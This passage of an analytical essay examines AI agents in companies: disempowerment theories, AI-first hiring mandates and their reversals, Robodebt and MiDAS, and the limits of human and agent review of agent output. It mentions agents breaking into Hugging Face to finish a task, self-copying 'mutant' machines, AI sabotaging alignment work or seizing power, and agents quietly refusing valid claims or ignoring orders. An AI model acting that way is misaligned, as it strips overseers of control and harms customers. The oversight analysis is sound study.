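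These employees clearly succeeded in informing outsiders. That is a modest kind of control, but voters and regulators can do little about a danger they have never heard of. An AI agent in Coxon's old job would have had no salary to give up, and probably no reason to write the posts unless someone had designed it to report such concerns.

### Machines that make more machines

OpenAI had not asked the agents to break into Hugging Face; they did it to finish a task. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2023) describes a slower problem that could arise even without a break-in. In its model, profit-maximizing companies use AI machines that can make either goods for people or more machines. Some machines, called "mutants", make more copies of themselves than the economy needs.

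In a simplified version with invented numbers, each ordinary machine makes one replacement for itself per round and spends the rest of its time on consumer goods, while each mutant makes 1.1 copies of itself and nothing for people. The economy starts with 999 ordinary machines and one mutant. After 50 rounds there are about 117 mutants, roughly a tenth of all machines. After 100 rounds there are nearly 13,800, or 93%.

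A market would normally prevent this, because people who want consumer goods wouldn't pay for machines that don't make them. But buyers who can't tell which machines make consumer goods pay the same price for all of them. Ely and Szentes find that when machines are not perfectly transparent, the only stable outcome cuts human consumption to "catastrophic levels". *An Economy of AI Agents* describes the result as zero consumption and an economy made up entirely of AI producing AI.

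Inspection can be less thorough in the simplified version. If inspectors found and scrapped a tenth of the mutants in each round, the rest would slowly die out, but if each mutant made two copies, inspectors would have to catch more than half. The inspection needed therefore depends on how fast the mutants multiply. Ely and Szentes show that competition alone may not protect people from machines that promote themselves, but not that any such machine exists or how long the process would take.

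At present, companies decide how many copies of an agent to run. Inside a company, the closest thing to a mutant might be an agent that helps plan the budget and keeps finding new work for agents. Each proposal could look sensible even if the extra spending gave customers nothing more. An accountant could catch this by comparing spending on agents with sales. It would be harder to notice if most sales were to other companies' agents, whose budgets were growing for the same reason.

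Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, dispute a related argument by Dan Hendrycks, who expects natural selection to give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Domestication may be a better comparison for today's agents than evolution in the wild. Companies choose which models to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed, so the traits that spread are mostly ones that somebody wanted. The comparison is less reassuring if buyers can't see what they are choosing, and it no longer applies if agents start deciding which agents to copy.

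### Owners, customers and voters

Davidson, who co-wrote the report on coups, also criticizes the argument for gradual disempowerment. In his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that people own the companies. If agents earn no wages, all the income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. Even if agents did earn wages, competition between easily copied workers could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. In the earlier example, the other 1,800 would then belong to shareholders. People as a group would still direct the whole economy, but most individuals would not, because few of them own much.

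This objection seriously weakens the economic half of the theory, but people can own something without controlling it. Property rights protect owners only as well as the government enforces them, and Patel's point about badly informed shareholders applies here too. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave historical examples in an interview with Robert Wiblin. English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings also once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads.

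The kings are an awkward example, though, because they fought openly to keep their power. Charles I was executed in 1649 and James II was deposed in 1688, both after long conflicts with Parliament. Owners who saw that they were losing control might also fight, and they would have better legal help than the claims director.

Customers have power too. An insurer whose agents refuse valid claims should lose business to one that pays them. This works as long as customers can recognize bad service and have money to spend elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a later stage in which automated companies trade mainly with each other and can prosper without selling anything to a person, an idea they take from Critch and Russell's "production web". But somebody would still own those companies and presumably want to spend the profits. For the production web to stop depending on human demand entirely,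 owners would have to stop watching their companies or the law would have to allow companies without human members.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory leaves out politics. He argues that in the theory, feedback loops only make things worse and people watch their own decline without organizing against it. But English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have demanded rules on AI through strikes and collective bargaining. Many of the people whose jobs are now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than the textile workers were. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so they would not all follow one path to the same outcome.

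Jedlička is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation and international coordination at length and explain why they expect both to be difficult. They warn, for example, that countries that hold back may fall behind economically, so that the most powerful economies end up with the most disempowered populations. But he is right that they say little about open conflict. They mostly assume that a state with advanced AI could predict and suppress it.

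His own examples also support part of the theory. He concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting success. The screenwriters could bargain because studios still needed their scripts. A strike by the insurer's 12 original employees would have stopped all claims processing, while a strike by the last four might have gone unnoticed for weeks. People who want to resist by withholding their work will have to do so while someone still needs it.

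### Aligned agents and concentrated power

Davidson thinks handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI is well aligned, since people are often selfish and incompetent. The claims director would have been better off with an agent that told her in the first month which claims it was refusing and why. It could also have warned her that she was running short of people who knew the work. Truthful AI advisers might similarly show the heads of rival companies and governments where their competition was leading and help them agree to stop. Because the process is gradual, Davidson also expects people to understand it better as it unfolds and to have better tools for responding.

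He also doubts that AI will remain loyal enough not to seize power but not loyal enough to look after people, as the theory requires. Companies will ask AI systems to improve alignment. If those systems are mostly trustworthy, their work should make later systems more trustworthy. If they secretly sabotage the work, the danger is an ordinary AI takeover.

Davidson then tries to make the best case against his own view and finds it more convincing than he expected. He imagines about 20 leading developers and hundreds of companies adapting their models for particular customers. The customers prefer agents that flatter them and play down distant risks, so the honest products lose customers. He still guesses that a world where everyone loses power despite solved technical alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He offers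 no calculation, and the estimate depends heavily on what "solved" means, because an agent can do exactly what its developer wants and still serve the company at the expense of everyone the company deals with.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two outcomes as one. The first is a loss of control to AI, in which nobody, including the chief executive, can change what the agents do. The second is a concentration of control, in which only a few people still can. A remedy for one can worsen the other. More obedient agents make it less likely that AI escapes control, but they also make it easier for one person, such as the coup plotter Davidson and colleagues describe, to run an institution without anyone else's consent.

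The two dangers can also reinforce each other. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with a great deal and could not easily use people to keep it in check. If the AI was misaligned, it would have an excellent opportunity to take power for itself.

In the claims office, the difference would show in how the agents respond to orders. If the director tells them to pay the claims they have been refusing and they find ways not to, the company has lost control to its software. But if they immediately obey her order to refuse claims she knows are valid, she is still in control, and the customers' only protection is that one of the four remaining employees might notice.

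## What AI-first mandates have done, and whether firms can reverse them

The claims office lost eight of its twelve people without dismissing anyone, and companies that use agents heavily seem to be changing in much the same way. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews that Nathan Wilmers and two colleagues conducted at 58 American companies that use its Claude models. About two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) reports that only two had laid people off because automation had eliminated their jobs, although another five had got rid of employees who flatly refused to use AI.

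Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned (Neely, 2026, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*). Ten companies hired more people because of AI, mainly to roll out the tools.

The researchers chose 58 companies for variety, from hedge funds to trucking firms, and *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) notes that they did not claim to describe the whole economy. All 58 are Anthropic customers, so AI has probably affected their hiring more than it has at a typical company. Layoffs may be undercounted, because managers talking to a supplier would probably rather mention unfilled posts than dismissals.

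### A hiring plan that ran ahead of the work

One of the companies introduced an agent to check documents against its approval rules, aiming to double each reviewer's output and hire over 90% fewer reviewers the following year. Neely writes that the company had cut its planned hiring, but Huxiu, in a longer account, describes the cut as a goal. According to Huxiu, managers soon found that they could not persuade people to take on twice the work. Some reviewers finished a document in two minutes while others still needed more than ten, and managers considered offering gift cards to speed them up.

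Suppose this company has 100 reviewers and expects its workload to double, so that without the agent it would hire another 100. It assumes that everyone will work twice as fast and hires only 10. If people actually speed up by 30%, the 110 reviewers can do the work of 143, but the company needs the work of 200. At that speed, it needs about 44 more reviewers. Recruiting them will take months, and in the meantime the quickest way to clear the backlog is for everyone to read less carefully.

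Another company decided it no longer needed junior analysts because its executives could use AI to query its databases themselves. This may well make the queries cheaper, but junior analysts also had to defend the results to someone senior, and Neely observes that juniors learn what to question by doing this.

### What larger surveys show

Surveys of ordinary companies find a much smaller effect. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so few can have run companies where agents did most of the work.

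Managers have also tended to expect more cuts than they made. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's headcount within a year. A year later, only 14% reported a reduction, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, while 39% expected one in the next year. If that forecast is too high by the same proportion, about 17% will report a reduction.

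The interviews and the surveys may differ partly because people count different things. A company that would have grown from 1,000 employees to 1,050, but stays at 1,000, has hired 50 fewer people. Its finance director could still reasonably report in a survey that employment has not changed.

Figures on job cuts also leave out these 50 people. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 121,401 American job cuts that employers blamed on AI between January and October 2026, about a fifth of all announced cuts. The October total was 1,265, the lowest of the year. In *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*, Rike and Buchanan (2026) suspect that some employers blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

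Hiring of young people has weakened, but economists disagree about why. Stanford researchers found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had lagged behind that of their peers, mostly because of weaker hiring, but they left open how much AI contributed. Economists at the payments company Stripe attributed 56% to 88% of the recent fall in young graduates' full-time employment to remote work and found no statistically significant effect of exposure to AI.

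None of these studies compares companies that have an AI-first hiring rule with similar companies that don't, so they cannot show how much difference the rule itself makes. Companies can also hire fewer people without such a rule. The finance chief of the software company ServiceNow told investors in October 2026 that because of efficiency gains "we're able to not hire as many people".

### Work that moves inside the firm

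The change has affected contractors before employees. Nine of the 58 companies cut outside contracts for work such as software development, customer service and legal services, and one financial company dropped more than 100 overseas data and development contractors. Some companies are also buying less software. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 32% of respondents' organizations had decided against buying at least one product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents.

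Both changes appear to move the firm boundary outward, but the firm rents the agents that do the work. A company that once depended a little on each of a dozen contractors and software sellers may now depend heavily on one supplier of AI models.

Building software in-house also has costs that are easy to overlook. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment tracker with AI, then realized that a ready-made one cost $30 to $100 a month and that somebody would have to maintain the homemade version. An equipment manufacturer found that AI could easily translate its product into ten languages, but dropped the idea because it had no support staff who spoke them.

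### Three companies that changed course

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had a stricter rule than Shopify's more than a year before Lütke's memo. It stopped hiring anyone except engineers in December 2023, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. By May 2024, its chatbot was helping with two thirds of customer service requests and, by Klarna's count, doing the work of 700 full-time agents.

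Counting requests can make a chatbot look more capable than it is. If an easy request takes a person 4 minutes and a hard one takes 15, and two thirds of requests are easy, a chatbot that handles only the easy ones takes over about 35% of the work. The writer Gergely Orosz tested Klarna's bot and found that it recited the company's documents accurately and then quickly passed him to a person.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. He said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). This is close to the mistake that Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts, because Klarna could measure cost and speed much more easily than how well it served customers.

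Klarna's reversal was narrower than the headlines suggested. The company gave customers back the option of talking to a person but kept AI as the default. At that point it had taken on just two freelance agents and still wasn't replacing most employees who left. Siemiatkowski expected the workforce to fall from 3,000 to 2,500 by the end of the year, according to heise online's *After AI offensive*. By early 2026, Klarna said its chatbot was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, as Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports.

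Klarna could do this cheaply because it had never stopped using human customer service agents. It still had a few thousand working through outside firms, and the skills it needed were common. In Williamson's terms, the work was generic enough to buy on the market at short notice.

Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, adopted a rule much like Shopify's in April 2025. Its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, told staff that a team would get new positions only if it could not automate more of its work, and that the company would gradually stop using contractors for work AI could handle. Like Lütke, he did not say how a team should prove that it could not automate more. The result Duolingo publicized was that it had made 148 courses with AI's help in about a year, whereas its first hundred had taken about twelve years.

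Many users reacted angrily. Within weeks von Ahn wrote that he did not expect AI to replace what employees did and that Duolingo was hiring as fast as before. He changed the tone of the policy without withdrawing the hiring rule, which makes it hard to tell whether the rule ever stopped anyone from hiring.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia completely reversed its decision, though on a much smaller matter. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. It took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologized, admitted it had not considered everything relevant, and let the 45 people keep their jobs.

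The bank had measured how many calls the bot took over, while the union looked at how much work was left. The union could do this because its members answered those calls, and it had a legal way to challenge the decision while they were still employed. AI-first hiring rules rarely face this kind of challenge because the people they affect most are applicants who never learn that a job might have existed.

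Some newer companies have no pre-AI workforce to return to. The chief operating officer of one AI startup in Anthropic's study spends 90% of the operating budget on tokens and 10% on people. Six startups estimated that without AI they would need, on average, four times as many employees. At that ratio, a startup with 25 people would have to hire 75 more to operate without AI.

### Targets for using AI

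Companies depend on their employees to learn what agents can do, and many employees have reasons not to tell them. Some companies push staff to use as much AI as possible, which is called "tokenmaxxing". Under such a policy, an employee who has an agent write a report three times and throws two away will look like a better user than a colleague who gets a good report on the first attempt.

Huxiu describes companies where AI has added to people's work. A few enthusiasts sent the IT department seven pages of instructions written by Claude, or used Claude to email the whole company. Their colleagues called these messages "Claude grenades", and one replied that he was not going to read them. If a company judged success by how much its employees used AI, these messages would count as successes.

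Other employees hide how much AI helps them. Two partners at a law firm called a paralegal into a meeting about his use of AI, and he expected to lose his job. They had noticed that his letters were better than everyone else's and wanted to learn how he wrote his prompts, but he refused to tell them. At another company, an executive discovered that staff were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs.

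They have good reason to be discreet. Of the AI uses whose benefits interviewees described, 55% increased the company's output and 19% cut its costs, but only 7% directly benefited employees and 1% gave them more rest. An expert asked to help automate her own work may also suspect that she will be the next to be replaced. One employee compared cooperating with such a project to building his own coffin.

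A manager deciding whether a job needs a person therefore has misleading evidence, because the records overstate how much useful work people do with AI and employees understate how much time it saves. Some companies respond with closer monitoring, which gives employees another reason to hide good shortcuts. One supervisor starts the day with an AI-written report on each employee's workload and errors, and can immediately ask why someone slowed down during a particular hour.

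Token costs may lead some companies to drop their usage targets, since about a fifth of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said operating costs were limiting their use of AI. A company could measure more accurately how much time AI saves by promising that nobody will lose a job for revealing a shortcut and by letting employees keep some of the hours they save, though it would then give up part of the saving.

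### Robodebt and MiDAS

Klarna's customers could switch to another company, and the bank's employees had a union. Two governments automated decisions about people who had neither protection, and the consequences took much longer to correct.

Australia launched its Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The scheme compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. Entitlements depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records covered a whole year, so the system treated people's income as the same in every fortnight of the year.

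The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* describes someone who worked full-time for six months, then stopped to study and claimed a student payment. If this person earned $26,000 in those six months, or $2,000 a fortnight, averaging would treat it as $1,000 a fortnight for the whole year, including the 13 fortnights in which the student earned nothing and was entitled to help. The error was predictable, because in 2014 about 53% of Australian casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods.

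Officials used to investigate such a discrepancy before claiming a debt. Robodebt dropped most of that work and left recipients to prove that they did not owe the money, often with payslips from years earlier. An AI-first hiring rule also shifts the burden of proof, but Robodebt's recipients were much less able to meet it than a manager at Shopify is. The government raised more than 400,000 of these debts and has since cancelled or repaid most of them, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

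The Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). During that time, oversight agencies held several inquiries and tribunal members repeatedly ruled against averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling helped one person, but the system kept producing new debts by the same method.

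The government later accepted in a court settlement that the averaged debts had no proper legal basis. BTW Media reports that the settlement included a $112 million fund in addition to refunds. The royal commission's 2023 report has a chapter, still sealed, that refers some people for civil or criminal action. A separate investigation found that twelve public servants had breached their code of conduct. According to SBS, it named only two of them, both former heads of the department.

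Michigan made a similar mistake earlier, in October 2013, when its unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The system could decide that a claimant had committed fraud without any employee looking at the case. It sometimes spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. It also treated failing to answer its questionnaire in time as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount.

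The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015, after almost two years. A state review later covered 62,784 findings from that period. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. Employees had played some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong, so having an employee involved was a weak safeguard. The figures do not show how much difference the employees made, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. In 2022, nine years after MiDAS started, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had falsely accused.

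| Decision | How long it lasted | Who forced the change | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank's job cuts | About a month | The staff union | 45 jobs, with the same people in them |
| Klarna's hiring freeze | About 17 months, then partly relaxed | Its own chief executive | Some human customer service |
| MiDAS's automatic fraud findings | Almost two years | Claimants and their lawyers | An employee's decision in each case |
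| Robodebt's income averaging | About four years | Recipients and their lawyers | Other evidence of what people earned |

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and a company might not share the two governments' legal and political reasons for not admitting a mistake. Still, change came fastest where people who could see the problem also had the power to contest the decision, and slowest where the organization could treat each complaint as an isolated error.

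### Fixed rules and agents

Neither system was an AI agent. The royal commission described Robodebt as an "extremely rigid" set of business rules that could not depart from specific, defined actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. An agent could read a letter from the student explaining that she had stopped working in June, ask for a payslip, or notice that an annual income figure doesn't show what she earned in a particular fortnight. Today's agents would probably avoid the particular mistake that ruined both schemes.

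AI agents' mistakes could also be harder to undo. Robodebt applied one rule to everyone, so once the government accepted that the rule was unlawful, it could search its records for every debt that depended on averaging. An agent may weigh the same evidence differently from one case to the next. If it wrongly refuses some of 400,000 claims for various reasons, nobody can find those claims by searching for a single formula, so somebody has to decide the cases again.

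Reviewing 400,000 cases at 20 minutes each would take about 133,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 80 people. Other agents could do a first pass, but the organization would then rely on the same technology that made the errors to find them. So an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes as Robodebt could do far less harm and still leave some of its victims without a remedy.

### Why going back is expensive

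The Commonwealth Bank could easily reverse its decision because the affected employees had not yet left. Six months later, the best of them might have taken other jobs. A company that left posts empty instead of dismissing staff has nobody to call back, and it can't tell from an empty post which tasks someone in that post would have done.

Companies may also have reorganized jobs around AI. Some companies in Anthropic's study merged the jobs of product manager, designer, programmer and tester into one. Others made a single person responsible for a customer from the first sales call onward. These jobs are manageable only with AI, so a company that wanted to stop using it would have to split them up again and find people to fill the separate roles. The study found that the most valuable uses of AI often involved this kind of reorganization, so the changes that companies have most reason to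 make may also be among the hardest to reverse.

Employees with no training in programming are also building tools that their colleagues depend on. A former airport operations manager made software for tracking vehicles, and a quality inspector at a chemical plant wrote a program that monitors filtration. Some of these new programmers didn't know they were using Python until Claude told them. When the inspector leaves, the plant may be left with a program that nobody understands and alarm settings that nobody can explain. This is an example of the rule debt that Hydari and Muzaffar describe, and in a factory it can stop production.

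### Depending on one supplier

Williamson called the change from a competitive purchase to mutual dependence the "fundamental transformation". With agents, this change happens as a company's staff write instructions that suit one model and learn where it tends to go wrong. The more of this work they would have to redo for another model, the more the supplier can charge.

Suppose a company pays its supplier $1 million a year and a rival offers the same service for $800,000. Switching would cost $600,000, because staff would have to retest every instruction and temporarily run both systems. The company would only break even over three years, so it has no financial reason to move in that period. If another year of building raises the switching cost to $1.5 million, the supplier could charge up to $1.3 million a year before the company would save money over three years by leaving.

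Suppliers have noticed how valuable this work is. iTiger's *The secret weapon in enterprise AI* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic send engineers to work closely with important customers and build systems for them, and how Google and Amazon use similar teams to lock in AI workloads. A supplier's engineers also learn things about the customer that are of little use elsewhere, so both sides lose something if the relationship ends. But the customer usually loses far more. A large supplier would hardly notice losing a customer with 200 employees, while that customer might be unable to send invoices.

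A buyer can protect itself before it signs, while other suppliers still want its business. It could ask for a limit on price increases, several months' notice before the supplier withdraws a model, and the right to take its instructions and records elsewhere.

The danger may be smaller than it was with older software. Many of the 58 companies use other AI tools alongside Claude. Instructions in ordinary English are easier to move than a program written for one database, and agents could do much of the retesting. This would make it cheaper to replace one supplier's agent with another's, but it would not help a company that needed people to do the work again.

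### How a company could test whether it can go back

A company could measure how much it depends on AI agents by having one team work without them for a week, at short notice. It would record how much of the usual work the team finished and how many errors it made, then repeat the test every year. If the team finished 70% of its work in the first year and 30% in the third, the company would know that it was losing the ability to go back to working without agents, even if the agents had worked perfectly throughout.

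A firm could test its dependence on a supplier by giving a tenth of its work to a different model for a month. It could test its ability to correct a mistake by picking a rule that its agents might have misread and timing how long staff take to find every customer affected. Each exercise takes time or money, and managers will be tempted to cancel them in a busy quarter, when the results would be most useful.

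A company should test the hiring rule separately, for example by listing the posts it refused because it judged that AI could do the work, and reviewing each one after a year. If it never reverses a refusal, either its first decisions were unusually good or its appeals process doesn't work. It should also record how long it takes to fill a post with a competent person after managers admit that an agent isn't good enough.

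The most convincing evidence that firms can reverse these mandates would come from a company that let agents do specialized work for several years, lost most of the people who knew how to do it, and then brought the work back under human control without a long interruption. Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank had easier reversals, because Klarna hired people with common skills and the bank kept employees who had never left.

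## Whether people can check what agents produce

A company can take work back from its agents only if somebody notices that they are doing it badly. The most detailed evidence on how hard this is comes from Anthropic, where agents are already part of nearly everyone's job. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's employment records, AI logs, staff surveys, calendars and interview scorecards, and on conversations with 17 employees. Anthropic sells the agents and published the study itself. It released only charts and totals, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results, as *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026) points out.

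### Six agent hours to every human hour

By August 2026, Anthropic's employees were directing six hours of agent work for every hour they worked themselves. In the research organization, the ratio was 19 to 1. Wilmers and colleagues calculated these ratios by adding up the time of every subagent (a helper that another agent starts) and assuming that employees worked 40 hours a week. If employees work 60 hours, the company-wide ratio is four to one. The ratios would be higher if they included agents that run entirely on their own.

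Agents spent most of each session waiting for people to reply, about 80% of the elapsed time overall, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, objects that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much, since an idle agent costs little. The waiting is mildly reassuring because it means people were not approving everything the moment it arrived, but it also gives everyone a reason to let agents carry on without asking.

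Employees have responded by writing standing instructions, building dashboards and getting agents to review each other, which the study calls meta-work. Its share of interactive Claude sessions rose from about 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring, and reached 29% in the infrastructure group. These are rough estimates, made by applying an automatic classifier to 2,000 one-line chat summaries.

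Junior staff fell from 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. The company tripled in size over the past year, so it was mostly adding experienced people rather than removing juniors. The junior share of hires barely changed outside the technical departments. About a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Managers now generally look more for autonomy and judgment than for expertise in a particular field, and they want people who can already tell whether an agent's work is good.

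### What equal revert rates can hide

Anthropic's engineers submit about five times as much code as they did in December 2025. The company is growing fast, so some of that increase might have happened without agents. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who took up coding agents with 74 who did not, and found that adopters' output rose sharply. They counted someone as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions, then compared the change in their output with the change among non-adopters over the same months. This controls for lasting differences between people and for anything that affected everyone at once.

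However, the engineers were not randomly assigned, which Wilmers and colleagues list as a limitation. An engineer who first tries an agent in the month she starts a big project would have written more code that month anyway. The comparison would be much stronger if the company had randomly chosen who got agents first.

Their comparison of code quality is more important for oversight. They compared code written by an agent with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and directory, and found no significant difference in how much of each someone deleted or reverted within 90 days. They also tracked signs of trouble, such as notes marking unfinished work and tests that pass only some of the time.

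This is better evidence than most companies have, but a revert happens only when somebody notices a fault. Suppose that 1,000 handwritten submissions contain 50 faults and colleagues find 80% of them, so they revert 40 submissions. Suppose also that 1,000 agent submissions contain 100 faults, but people read them less carefully and find only 40%, so they again revert 40. The revert rate is 4% in both cases, but 60 faults remain in the agents' code and 10 in the handwritten code. Nothing suggests that this has happened at Anthropic, but nobody could tell from the revert figures if it had.

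Even if agents' code is as good as people's, a company that produces five times as much code has about five times as many faults to find.

### Reading everything

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long an employee would need to read a week's output from her agents. They counted each token as three quarters of a word and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department.

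| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At the study's reading speed, an engineer would need 424 hours to read one week of agent output, which is more than six million words. A week has only 168 hours, so the engineers could not keep up even if they read nonstop. An engineer who set aside ten hours a week would read about 2% of the output.

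That number is a poor measure of whether people have lost control. Managers don't read every email and discarded draft their staff write. Much of an agent's output consists of intermediate steps that stop mattering once the work is done, and a person can often check the result directly. If an agent writes 50,000 words while finding out why a website is slow, the engineer mainly needs to know whether its fix made the site faster.

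Although the reading figures overstate how much output people need to look at, they understate how long a proper check takes. Reading a contract or a piece of code at 250 words a minute is not the same as checking it. A reviewer may need an hour to decide whether one clause conflicts with another document. A company needs to find the serious errors without reading everything, and it can try to do so in several ways.

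### Sampling and tests

A random sample of a few hundred decisions can reveal a common error, however many decisions the agents make. Academics now have to check agents' work too. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents carry out a whole review of the research on human-AI collaboration. The agents found 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts, and included 420 papers after reading the full text. The researchers then checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. They called this a sanity check, which is a fair description, because a person who checks 30 papers and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 10%. She would have to check about 300 to lower that limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

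Sampling works worst for errors that fall on a small group. Suppose one customer in a thousand uses a foreign calendar, and an agent misreads their dates and gets every one of their cases wrong. A random sample of 400 cases has a 67% chance of containing none of them. The company could deliberately draw some cases from each group of customers, but then it has to guess which groups matter. Sampling also usually finds an error after the agent has acted on it, so it works for mistakes that can be corrected later, such as a misfiled invoice, but not for ones like deleting a database.

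Automatic tests can run on everything before it goes out, without tiring as a human reviewer would, but a test covers only what its author thought of. Suppose a shop allows returns within 30 days, meaning 30 days from delivery, and an agent takes this to mean 30 days from the order. The agent writes a program that counts from the order date and a test that confirms it does, so the test passes despite the mistake. Someone who knew the policy could have prevented this by writing the test before the agent started. A company short of reviewers might therefore do better to have its experts write tests than read output. This helps only when someone can state the requirements in advance.

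### Sending the risky cases to people

A company could also save its reviewers for cases where a mistake would be expensive. If an agent has a 5% chance of wrongly paying a $50 refund, the expected loss is $2.50, so a $20 review would cost more than it saves. If it has a 0.1% chance of wrongly sending $2 million, the expected loss is $2,000, and the review is worth paying for.

Researchers have begun to work out such rules more carefully. In *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026), the AI assesses each factor in a decision separately, and the company pays for human judgment only where it is likely to affect the final choice. For example, a person reviewing a loan application might check the applicant's income, because a different figure would change the decision, but skip her employment history, because correcting it would not. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in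 Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives rules for when a company should release an agent's answer and when it should escalate the answer to a person, with the aim of automating as much as possible while still meeting the standards of human experts.

This assumes that the company knows which cases are risky, but it often relies on the agent to identify them. One engineer at Anthropic compared agents' requests to those of children, who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about bleeding. Hochstein thinks this is because agents have no good model of what the person is doing or how busy she is. An agent that raises the alarm about everything will teach people to ignore it, but one that describes a dangerous step as routine is worse, because nobody will notice the step.

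Thresholds can also miss a mistake that many agents make at once. The $50 refund is too small to check, but if every copy of the agent misreads the same rule and together they pay 40,000 such refunds, the company loses $2 million without any refund crossing the threshold. Limits on totals would help. For example, the company could stop all refunds once they exceed twice the usual weekly amount, even before anyone knows what went wrong.

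### Agents that review agents

Employees at Anthropic already have one agent review another's output, and some have built agents that sort through other agents' requests. Review by agents is the only kind that can clearly grow as fast as the work does. Adding a fifth reviewer costs a company very little, but how much safety that adds depends on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes.

Suppose each reviewing agent misses 20% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, two agents together miss 4% of errors, and three miss less than 1%. Now suppose each agent still misses 20% when tested alone, but a tenth of all errors are ones that none of the agents can detect, perhaps because they all learned the same false fact, and their mistakes on the remaining errors are independent.

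| Reviewing agents | Errors missed if independent | Errors missed with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

Almost all the errors that get past the second reviewer fall in the shared blind spot. A company that tested one agent and cubed its miss rate would expect three reviewers to let through 0.8% of errors. The actual figure is over 10%, and each of those bad decisions would have three approvals on file.

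Using different models should reduce the overlap. Vaccaro and colleagues had a model from another family check their pipeline, and it agreed closely with the original agents. They cautioned that agreement between two models does not establish accuracy, because models from different families may still make similar errors. To find out how many errors all the agents miss, someone has to check a sample of the work they all approved, using a method that does not depend on any of them. For the returns policy, that could simply mean phoning a customer whose refund the shop refused.

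### How well people review

Each of these methods ends with a person checking whether a small part of the work is right. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people tend to be bad at this. She observed that designers automate a process because they think operators are unreliable, then leave the operators whatever tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The remaining work is mostly monitoring, and even a motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens.

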